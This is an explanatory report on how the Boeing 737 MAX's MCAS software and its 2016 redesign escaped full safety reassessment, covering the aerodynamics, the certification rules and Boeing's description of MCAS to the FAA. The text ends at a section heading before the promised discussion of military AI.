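# The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS: how a consequential software change escaped full safety reassessment, and what it means for military AI

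## The aircraft, the software and how a changed airliner is certified

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine, single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a family that entered service in 1968. Its flight-control computers run the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function that earlier 737 airliners lacked. MCAS can push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. In March 2016 the leaders of Boeing's 737 MAX program approved a redesign that let MCAS act in more conditions and move that surface about four times as far. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff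 from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover from the dive. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including a large increase in its power to lower the nose, according to *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), an article in the trade publication AIN. A change that large should have prompted a reassessment of the whole system's safety. Explaining why it did not requires some aerodynamics and a longer account of how manufacturers and regulators classify changes.

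### Pitch, stall and trim

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond that point the air stops following the wing's upper surface, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. (An aerodynamic stall has nothing to do with the engines stopping.) Pilots usually recover by pushing the nose down until air flows properly over the wing again. Two vanes, one on each side of the 737's forward fuselage, measure the AOA.

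Pilots raise and lower the nose with two surfaces at the tail, the horizontal stabilizer and the elevator. The stabilizer looks like a small wing and can tilt. The elevator is a hinged flap at the back of the stabilizer that moves when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Pilots use the elevator for moment-to-moment corrections, and they trim the aircraft by tilting the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its attitude with no force on the column. On the 737 they trim with switches on the control wheel, and automatic systems can also move the stabilizer. If it moves when it should not, the crew can flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

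The stabilizer is more powerful than the elevator. If it is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot counteract it, however hard the pilot pulls. After the crashes, the FAA found that several MCAS commands in a row could leave the stabilizer too far out of trim for the crew to counter with the elevator alone.

### Why Boeing kept the 737

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that it promised would use up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was dismissive at first. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011 that he did not expect the company to put new engines on the 737, and that the right choice was probably a new small airplane toward the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering a replacement since 2005.

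That position lasted a few months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a call in the spring of 2011 from the head of American Airlines to the head of Boeing, citing the *New York Times*. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade and was about to order hundreds from Airbus. On 20 July American announced that it would buy 260 aircraft of the A320 family, 130 of them A320neos, and pledged to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. By the end of August Boeing had launched it, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

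Cost also favored re-engining the 737. In 2011 the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that a new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. A modified 737 would also arrive sooner. Unlike with a new design, pilots who already flew the 737 might need only a short course, with no simulator time, if the FAA agreed that the two aircraft were alike enough. Avoiding simulator training became one of the program's main principles. By the time the MAX was certified, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers. Because much of the aircraft's appeal was its similarity to the earlier 737, Boeing had a reason to be wary of any feature that looked new.

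The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But their findings rest largely on internal Boeing documents and interviews, and little of the commercial background is in dispute.

### Larger engines and a lighter control column

The 737 sits low to the ground because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the MAX's predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), hung 17 inches above the ground, compared with 28 inches on Boeing's 787. The MAX's engine, the LEAP-1B, has a larger fan and would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted it further forward and higher on the wing and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

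In their new position, the engines and their casings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack and medium speeds. Boeing found this through its own analysis and tests during preliminary design, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that, near a stall and in tight maneuvers, the control column would have felt lighter than FAA regulations allow. Pilots rely on the column growing heavier as the nose rises to warn them against pulling too far. If it grows lighter instead, they may drift toward a stall with less effort and less notice.

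The House staff describe the problem more strongly than the FAA does. They write of "aerodynamic instability" and say that engine thrust at a high angle of attack would pitch the aircraft up further, toward a stall. The FAA had some interest in the milder description because it had certified the MAX, but its account is more exact about which requirements the aircraft would have missed. The FAA also notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions. MCAS thus began as a way to meet rules about how the controls feel at the extremes of flight, which helps explain why so few people thought it dangerous.

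Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem. Boeing then made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the stabilizer to bring the nose down, and a pilot who keeps pulling back feels a heavier column. The FAA says the 737 MAX could not meet the agency's regulations without MCAS or something comparable.

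MCAS is conventional software. It runs a control law, a fixed rule that turns sensor readings into commands. When the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, MCAS moves the stabilizer by a set amount. Both the threshold and the amount depend on speed, and engineers chose them. Nothing in the system learned from data, and its response to a given reading was easy to predict. On the accident flights, the software applied its rule to a false reading. Any lesson for AI therefore has to come from how people classified and checked the software.

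### How the FAA certifies a changed aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. It must show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the change, comply with the applicable requirements, but it does not have to reassess the rest of the design. The Changed Product Rule determines which version of the requirements applies.

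The original 737 received its certificate in December 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing applied for certification on 30 June 2012, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's filing that day listed 201 significant changes from the 737-800, the closest NG model, and 13 of them concerned flight controls. The filing mentioned MCAS briefly among the software changes.

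The manufacturer, or "applicant", must show by analysis, testing or both that the design complies. For systems critical to safe flight, it usually does this through a set of safety assessments that build on one another. A functional hazard assessment (FHA) identifies what could go wrong with each function and rates how severe the result would be. A failure modes and effects analysis traces individual failures to their consequences, while a fault tree analysis works back from a bad outcome to the failures that could cause it. The system safety assessment (SSA) draws on this work to show that a system's failures are rare enough for their severity. The manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them.

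The NTSB points out that the severity rating determines the requirements for the equipment, the crew procedures and the training. If the rating is too low, the system may be held to the wrong standard even if every later document correctly follows from that rating.

The FAA can keep a certification decision for its own engineers or delegate it to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It has to choose what to examine itself based on what it knows at the time, much of which comes from the manufacturer. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that, for MCAS, Boeing's formal safety assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers told the inspector general that such timing "isn't unusual". Even if that is true, the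 agency had settled most of its priorities before it received the documents that described the hazard.

After the crashes, the FAA took a different approach to the revised MCAS, keeping every compliance finding and approval for itself. More than 40 of its engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October 2020. The FAA checked them, found that the design complied and approved it on 17 November.

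### Four ratings for one change

When people in the industry call a change big or small, they may be referring to any of at least four certification judgments, which different people make at different times and from different documents.

The FAA's specialists pay more attention to a new function than to an extension of something the FAA has already accepted. For a new function, they may open an issue paper, a document for recording and settling a certification question that needs special care. Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on the 737 NG. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing employee had warned, in the summary of a 2013 meeting, of "greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasized that MCAS was new.

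Severity describes what happens if the function fails, on a scale that runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. Each step up requires a lower probability of failure and stronger protection in the design. A major failure, for example, might reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload. How new a function is doesn't determine how severe its failure would be. An entirely new reading light can fail without hurting anyone, but changing a single number in an old flight-control program might bring down an aircraft.

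Either the FAA's own staff or an Authorized Representative (AR), a Boeing employee with the power to make findings for the agency, approves the work. The choice between them should depend on how novel the system is and how severe the effects of a failure could be, so poor information about either can lead to the wrong choice.

A separate group within the FAA, the Flight Standardization Board, sets the minimum training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to another. Training requirements have their own scale, and Boeing wanted Level B for the MAX, which means computer or lecture instruction without a flight simulator. The board considers what pilots must know and do, and it too depends on others to tell it what the aircraft does.

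The 2016 redesign of MCAS raised the limit on how far the function could move the stabilizer and extended it to low-speed flight. A change like this doesn't make a function more novel, but it may make a failure far more severe. The FAA might then want to approve the change itself, and pilots might need practice in handling a malfunction. Someone therefore has to reassess the other three ratings, but the unchanged novelty rating gives no one a reason to do so.

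Under-classification means putting a change in a lower review category than its possible effects warrant. It can happen on any of the four scales. Self-classification means that the developer, rather than an outside authority, decides how important its own change is and therefore how much review it gets. Self-classification need not lead to under-classification, because a company knows its own design better than any regulator does and may rate its changes strictly. A change can also be under-classified even after its hazards have been re-evaluated. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots evaluate the MCAS hazards again in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and concluded that the severity rating should stay the same. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described the same change as an evolution from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive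 system".

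## How MCAS worked and what the 2016 redesign changed

MCAS took in several readings, including angle of attack, speed and flap position, and tilted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. Boeing produced three versions, one for an Air Force tanker and two for the 737 MAX. Both aircraft that crashed had the last version, which dates from March 2016.

### From the vane to the stabilizer

The 737 MAX has two flight control computers. Both hold the MCAS software, but only one runs it on each flight. The left computer runs it first after the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. Each computer gets angle-of-attack readings from the vane on its own side of the fuselage, so MCAS worked from one vane at a time. A broken left vane could leave MCAS unaffected on one flight and trigger it on the next.

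The vanes stick out into the airflow, where things can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged these sensors on US aircraft. The 737 MAX's cockpit display software compared the two vanes, and Boeing intended it to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when their readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. MCAS did not use this comparison, and for most airlines the message did not work either. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said at an October 2019 hearing that the alert worked only if the airline had bought an upgraded package (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

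MCAS could activate only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. (Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing to get more lift at low speed.) It therefore could not activate during takeoff itself, but once the crew retracted the flaps soon afterwards, a false reading could trigger it.

MCAS activated when the angle-of-attack reading crossed a threshold that varied with the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The computer then ordered the trim motor to move the stabilizer nose-down by an amount it looked up from the angle of attack and the Mach number. The maximum was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

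MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 trim units per second, according to Boeing maintenance training material that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure printed in its hearing record. One trim unit is one degree. A technical description posted after the Lion Air crash in *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, gives the same speed, though a forum post is weak evidence on its own. With the flaps up, the 737's automatic trim otherwise moves the stabilizer at 0.09 units per second, a third of that rate.

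If the angle of attack really was high, the nose came down, the reading dropped below a second threshold, and MCAS returned the stabilizer to its starting position. But if a vane was stuck at a high reading, the reading didn't fall however far the nose dropped, so MCAS never reversed the trim it had applied.

After one full movement of the stabilizer, MCAS stopped until something reset it, such as the pilot pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Pressing them stopped MCAS at once and could reverse what it had done. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who used the switches would trim all the way back to neutral, so each new movement would start from the same place. A pilot who pressed them only briefly left part of the last movement in place and allowed MCAS to add another.

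### Ways to stop it

Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the nose drops without warning. On earlier 737s, this would have stopped the trim motor, because switches under the column cut off any stabilizer movement that opposed the pilot. MCAS had to trim nose-down even while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the switching on the first officer's side to disable the cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The pilot could still raise the nose with the elevator, up to a point, but pulling back no longer stopped the stabilizer.

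The pilots still had the trim switches, which gave them five seconds before MCAS could act again, and the two cutout switches. Moving either cutout switch stopped MCAS but left the pilots only a hand wheel for trimming. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have kept MCAS from acting, but only a pilot who knew the conditions under which it operated would have had a reason to try either.

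The crew did have a clue in the trim wheels beside their knees, which turn whenever the stabilizer moves. But the wheels also turn during normal flight, because the older speed trim function moves the stabilizer too. The Indonesian investigators, whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

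### Three versions

Boeing first used MCAS on the KC-46, a military refueling tanker based on its 767 airliner. A tanker's balance shifts as it moves fuel between its tanks and pumps it to other aircraft. For the 737 MAX, Boeing reused the name and the general idea but left out several of the tanker's protections.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, original design | 737 MAX, March 2016 design |
|---|---|---|---|
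| When it could act | High angle of attack | High angle of attack, high speed and high G-force | High angle of attack, at low speeds as well as high |
| AOA sensors in use | At least two | One at a time | One at a time |
| Largest single movement | Limited; no figure in degrees | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated movements | No, one per activation | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of pulling the column | Stopped MCAS | Did not stop MCAS | Did not stop MCAS |

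The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure contrasts the tanker with the 737 MAX in general, and doesn't distinguish the original MAX design from the 2016 redesign on sensors, repeated activation or the control column. The redesign differed from the original by making each activation larger and allowing MCAS to activate in far more ordinary flying. Most of what made MCAS hard to stop was therefore probably there before 2016.

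The evidence for the original design is uneven. The committee's staff take both limits, 0.6 and 2.5 degrees, from Boeing's requirement sheets, but they rely on *New York Times* reporting for the G-force condition.

### Why low speed called for more movement

Boeing designed the original MCAS for a test maneuver called a wind-up turn, in which the pilot holds a high speed and banks into a tighter and tighter turn, pulling back on the column to raise the angle of attack. The MAX's control column felt too light in this maneuver.

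A turn like this produces a high G-force because lift grows with the square of speed and, until the aircraft nears a stall, roughly in proportion to the angle of attack. At its stalling speed in level flight, an aircraft needs its maximum angle of attack just to hold up its own weight. At one and a half times that speed, the same angle produces 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as much lift, and everyone on board feels more than twice their normal weight. Straight and level flight produces 1 G, and a 30-degree bank, steep for an airliner, raises that only to about 1.15. High speed combined with a high angle of attack therefore nearly always means high G. MCAS as originally designed was needed only in high-G conditions, so requiring a high G-force before it activated took away almost none of its usefulness.

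Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly as it neared a stall at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes MCAS's new task as reducing the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack. A slow approach to a stall with the wings level happens at about 1 G, so MCAS would have stayed off when it was needed if Boeing had kept the G-force condition.

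The stabilizer was also less effective at low speed. The force from each degree of tilt falls with the square of speed, so at half the speed each degree produces a quarter of the force. Four times the original 0.6 degrees is 2.4 degrees, close to the new limit of 2.5. This is only a rough check, because the forces that push the nose up also change with speed, and Boeing's engineers had to allow for both. Still, it suggests that the larger limit was an ordinary answer to an aerodynamic problem, one that engineers could have reached without being reckless.

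The G-force condition had also worked as a safeguard, whether or not anyone intended it as one. A jammed or broken AOA vane can falsely indicate that the nose is dangerously high, but it cannot produce a high G-force. In a routine climb at 1 G, a false reading would therefore not have activated the original MCAS. Once Boeing removed the G-force condition, a single false reading was enough to activate MCAS if the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

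Those are normal conditions in the first minutes of a flight. In an April 2016 email, after the program's leaders had approved the change, a Boeing manager described it as addressing "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics". But the software could also act at low altitude during a normal climb, where the crew had the least room to recover. MCAS could also move the stabilizer furthest there, because the Mach number is low.

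### What 4 seconds and 10 seconds meant

In one activation, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second until it reaches the limit. The original design would reach its limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds. At low speed, the 2016 design would take 9.3 seconds to reach its limit of 2.5 degrees.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing requirement sheet from July 2015 put a pilot's typical reaction time to an unwanted MCAS activation at about 4 seconds. It also noted a slow reaction time of more than 10 seconds, which came from a test pilot in a simulator in November 2012.

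The table below assumes that a false reading has triggered MCAS, which then orders the full movement its limit allows. For the original design, it also assumes that the G-force condition was met. The last two columns assume that the pilot touches the trim switches just long enough to reset MCAS, without reversing any of that movement.

| Design | After 4 seconds | After 10 seconds | After two full movements | After three full movements |
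|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6° | 0.6° | 1.2° | 1.8° |
| 2016, high speed | 0.65° | 0.65° | 1.3° | 1.95° |
| 2016, low speed | 1.1° | 2.5° | 5.0° | 7.5° |

In the original design, the stabilizer had stopped by the time a typical pilot reacted, so a slow pilot would have found it in the same position. After the redesign, at low speed, it was still moving at 4 seconds, and by 10 seconds it had moved more than twice as far as it had at 4. The high-speed row hardly differs from the original, so anyone who checked the new design only at high speed would have seen almost no change.

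The limit also applied to each movement separately. Boeing's 2019 presentation on MCAS, in the hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, stated that even with erroneous input the software would hold to 2.5 degrees of "maximum incremental stabilizer movement". Two full movements could therefore add up to 5 degrees in about 24 seconds, including the five-second pause between them. The stabilizer can travel about 17 degrees, but most of that range is in the nose-up direction. If the crew had trimmed the aircraft to 5 units, two uncorrected movements would bring the stabilizer almost to its nose-down stop. On such an aircraft, the stabilizer could not move the full 7.5 degrees shown in the last column.

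In the same presentation, Boeing acknowledged that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated unintended activation during development and judged it no worse than a single one. That is correct only if the pilot trims fully back to neutral every time; otherwise, the second activation adds to the trim remaining from the first. The first three safety issues on the FAA's list of those it reviewed after the crashes were the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands after a reset and the amount of trim that MCAS could apply, and each makes the other two worse.

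Real crews did counter MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times. Twenty full movements would total 50 degrees, about three times the stabilizer's entire range, so the pilots must have cut short or reversed most of them. But MCAS activated again each time they stopped trimming, so a few incomplete corrections were enough for nose-down trim to build up.

The number of degrees the stabilizer moves is an imperfect measure of danger. Each degree has more effect at high speed than at low speed, so 0.65 degrees at high speed was not necessarily milder than 2.5 degrees at low speed. The effect can also grow after the stabilizer stops moving. If MCAS pitches the aircraft down at low speed, the aircraft begins to accelerate, and the same stabilizer angle then pushes the nose down harder.

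In the 2012 simulator test, the test pilot found a slow reaction catastrophic even though the limit was still 0.6 degrees, because of the "inability to arrest the airplane overspeed". Boeing has explained that in its simulator assessments the stabilizer could move past the MCAS limit before the pilot responded, so the result does not correspond directly to the first row of the table. But slow reactions were clearly a concern before anyone proposed the 2.5-degree limit.

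Boeing kept its note about reaction times in the requirement sheet, so the revision of 30 March 2016 contained both the new limit and the old finding about a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react. The six seconds between a typical reaction and a slow one added nothing to the stabilizer's movement under the original limit, but could add 1.4 degrees under the new one, more than twice the original maximum.

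## Why MCAS was not reviewed as a new function

MCAS was new to the 737, but the FAA never examined it as a new function. This was partly because the Changed Product Rule left the angle-of-attack vanes out of the review. Most of the rest of the explanation is a decision Boeing staff made in 2013 about how to describe the software.

### The Changed Product Rule

The FAA adopted the rule in June 2000 because manufacturers had been changing approved aircraft a little at a time, until some differed greatly from the original without having to meet current safety standards. Under the rule, a manufacturer must meet the standards in force on the day it applies for approval of a change, unless it can justify an exception.

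When Boeing applied, the guidance in force was the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2010), which divides changes into three classes. A change is substantial, and needs a new type certificate, if it alters the design, power, thrust or weight so much that the FAA would have to reinvestigate nearly the whole aircraft. A significant change needs only an amended certificate but must meet the latest standards, while a change that is not significant may meet older ones. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its earlier certification no longer hold.

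Even after a significant change, the manufacturer may use an older standard for areas the change does not affect, or where the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical to meet. The manufacturer initially classifies the change and proposes any exceptions, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

On 21 July 2012, three weeks after Boeing applied, the FAA found that the first MAX model was a "significant product level change", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The MAX thus went into the strictest class short of a new certificate. (In 2019 an FAA web page described the MAX as having "minor changes" from the NG. That is hard to square with the 2012 finding, because in its slides on the rule the FAA treats minor changes as automatically not significant.)

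Boeing then sought exceptions and, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, received them for about 40 regulations. One exception concerned cockpit alerts. To meet the latest standard, Boeing would have needed something like the system on its 787, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. A June 2012 presentation obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure shows that Boeing staff planned to argue that such a system was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. They also expected a "significant impact" on pilot training. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think the newer system might have reduced the pilots' confusion on the accident flights.

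### The sensors outside the review

The rule limits the manufacturer's review to "the change and areas affected by the change". When Boeing applied, the text still said "changed product", which taken literally meant the entire aircraft. The FAA replaced those words in December 2012, explaining in the Federal Register (2012) that it had never intended to make manufacturers re-examine everything and had never made them do so. The amendment therefore probably made little difference to the MAX.

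The FAA gave two examples of an affected area. A new cargo door in one part of the fuselage may change the load on the floor in another. More powerful engines may change the minimum speed at which pilots can control the aircraft. In both examples, the manufacturer's change to one part affects another part that it did not change.

MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack vanes but did not alter the sensing system, which Boeing had kept from the NG. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the system was therefore neither a change nor an area affected by one. But a broken vane could now set off MCAS, which could not happen on the NG. The panel found that adding MCAS had invalidated some of the older assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them.

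Members of the panel proposed adding a third category to the review, "areas affecting a change", which would have included the vanes. They also proposed, more broadly, that the FAA presume a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Adding a category would still require someone to think of everything a new function depended on, whereas the presumption would require the manufacturer to justify leaving something out. The presumption could create a great deal of work on an aircraft with 201 listed changes, and the members suggested scaling each assessment to the change's effect on the aircraft.

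The panel says the rule was always meant to require this "top-down" approach, whereas Boeing's submissions worked from the bottom up, showing separately that each change met the relevant regulations. But the FAA uses "top down" to mean starting from the latest standards and working down through the exceptions. Given what the agency wrote in 2012, the panel's account of the original intention is doubtful, though the panel's proposal may still be a good one.

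Software also fit poorly into the classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the guidance on substantial changes concentrated on large structural alterations and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role. The panel was criticizing the edition the FAA introduced in March 2016, but the edition Boeing started under had a similar emphasis. It told manufacturers to add up earlier changes that had not triggered newer standards. For example, if an aircraft's weight had already risen by 10 percent and then 15 percent, a further 5 percent should count as an increase of about 30 percent, but manufacturers could not add up software changes this way. The FAA also initially asked for only a high-level description of each change, without "complex technical details", which may help explain why Boeing's initial filing mentioned MCAS so briefly.

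Yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule and its guidance. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. But the panel heard FAA officials disagree about how to apply the rule, and noted that the agency had never clearly defined words such as "affect". The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the government's online text of the rule, still contains the wording about affected areas, and a committee was still reporting on the rule in the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

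Boeing could have reviewed more than the rule required. The company had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing aircraft systems that includes guidance on modifying existing aircraft. The panel thought Boeing should have used that guidance to assess MCAS as a complete function, including the unchanged parts it relied on. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the Changed Product Rule and still fall short of what the industry considered good practice.

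A new type certificate might not have helped. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who all said it would have brought neither closer scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee in June 2020 that this was "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate had let Boeing avoid later safety rules, including those on alerts. Boeing did need an exception to keep the old alerts, which supports the engineer's point about them. But the FAA depended on Boeing's description to understand how MCAS worked, and a new certificate would not by itself have changed that.

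### An addition to Speed Trim

By the spring of 2013, Boeing's managers were watching for anything that might push pilot training above Level B. On 4 May, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues on the program. One was training, and the concerns listed under it included an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS.

Later that month, a group of employees discussed the name MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found their entry of 21 May in the database Boeing used to track compliance. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", they wrote, because manuals and training would have to change. They recommended looking into dropping the name and treating the function as "revised speed trim".

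An email of 7 June summarized the group's decision. This was the email that warned of "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. Staff would keep using the name MCAS internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". They would also make sure a presentation to the European regulator was consistent with this.

The group asked an Authorized Representative, who was supposed to look after the FAA's interests, to accept the plan, and the representative agreed. According to the email, the plan would let Boeing keep the name without creating extra work on training and maintenance manuals. None of the reasons the committee quotes from these records concerned what MCAS did or what might happen if it failed.

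The group included no senior Boeing officials, so its records are weak evidence of a plan by the company's leaders. But Boeing later treated MCAS as part of speed trim. A November 2012 design memo included a separate cockpit light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed to activate. Boeing later dropped the light, and John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, testified that the existing speed trim warning light had taken over its function. After the crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, still described MCAS to Congress as an extension of speed trim.

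The description was also technically correct, as the committee's staff concede, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Some people at Boeing probably believed it was fair. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the company's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because the KC-46 tanker already had a version. The panel disagreed because it thought the MAX version differed enough from the tanker's, in what it did and how it was built, that Boeing should have clearly told the FAA's technical staff it was novel.

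### What Boeing told the FAA

In a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure on 3 September 2020, Boeing's chief counsel for regulatory and legislative affairs wrote that "Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA". Boeing said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system over many years, identifying it by name and expressly calling it "new". It said the 2013 discussion had ended when the team recommended keeping the name MCAS and its manager agreed.

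The committee's staff agree that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that some of it described the function as new. They object that the letter leaves out the other half of the decision, which was to call MCAS an addition to speed trim when talking to outsiders. In their view, the employees were deciding how to present MCAS to the FAA, not whether to disclose it.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because the FAA could know MCAS's name, and even that it was new, without knowing that a single vane could trigger it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA engineers aware of the system's architecture, its inputs or the limits on what it could do. But the panel did not see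 what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings, so some of them may have heard more than the documents contain.

Some of the fragmentation came from the way manufacturers document a changed aircraft. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of NG documents, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. An FAA engineer would have had to find and combine the pieces to understand the whole function. That would have been a problem whatever Boeing called MCAS, but an engineer who thought of it as a small addition to speed trim had less reason to try.

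The Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, provides the best evidence that Boeing's description of MCAS mattered. Early in the program, Boeing gave the FAA limited information about MCAS and presented it as a modification of speed trim that would activate only under limited conditions. As a result, the inspector general found, the FAA did not make MCAS an area of emphasis, and its engineers did not discuss it with Boeing in more detail. The label was only part of the reason, since Boeing had also told the FAA that MCAS would rarely activate, which was a reasonable description of the original design.

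### Human-factors tests and issue papers

Human-factors specialists study how people use and misunderstand equipment in practice. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS was a significant functional change, but nobody singled it out for this kind of scrutiny, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it. FAA regulation 14 CFR 25.1302 requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the equipment installed for their use. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this rule, and no one assessed whether it complied.

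MCAS had no switch or warning light of its own and worked without the pilots' involvement, which makes the omission easier to understand, but the pilots had to stop it if it went wrong. Boeing's test pilots flew MCAS failures in a simulator to rate the hazard, but this was not a substitute for human-factors testing. A test pilot trying out a particular malfunction knows that it is coming and how to respond, and the panel did not consider Boeing's test pilots representative of the airline pilots who would fly the aircraft.

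The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted 88 issue papers on the MAX, including four on flight controls and two on software, but none was specifically about MCAS. An issue paper sets out the manufacturer's position and the FAA's, and all of them must be closed before the FAA can certify the aircraft. If existing regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can also write special conditions, which are additional safety requirements for that design.

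The Joint Authorities Technical Review argues that MCAS should have had an issue paper because it used the stabilizer in a new way that the regulations had never accounted for. Pilots trim to take force off the control column, but MCAS moved the stabilizer to add force. The panel believes that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, and the analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

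The argument that MCAS was a new function is fairly strong, though Boeing could dispute it. Speed trim also moved the stabilizer to make the aircraft more stable, and the FAA had accepted this on the NG. But the FAA had accepted speed trim for a different task, and its approval was little evidence that moving the stabilizer was a safe way to correct the feel of the column near a stall.

It is harder to judge whether an issue paper would have exposed the danger. The FAA used one to raise a related concern, that the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that its earlier amended-certificate projects set no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer on 26 January 2016. An issue paper could thus force Boeing to respond in writing, but the FAA did not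 have to press for a better response.

FAA engineers might have examined MCAS closely in 2013 and found it acceptable, because it still had its milder original design. But the FAA had warned in its 2010 guidance that changes made during a certification program might require reassessing which standards applied. If someone had told the engineers about the redesign, an issue paper on MCAS would have given them a written record of the original limits to compare it with.

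## How the danger of an MCAS failure was rated

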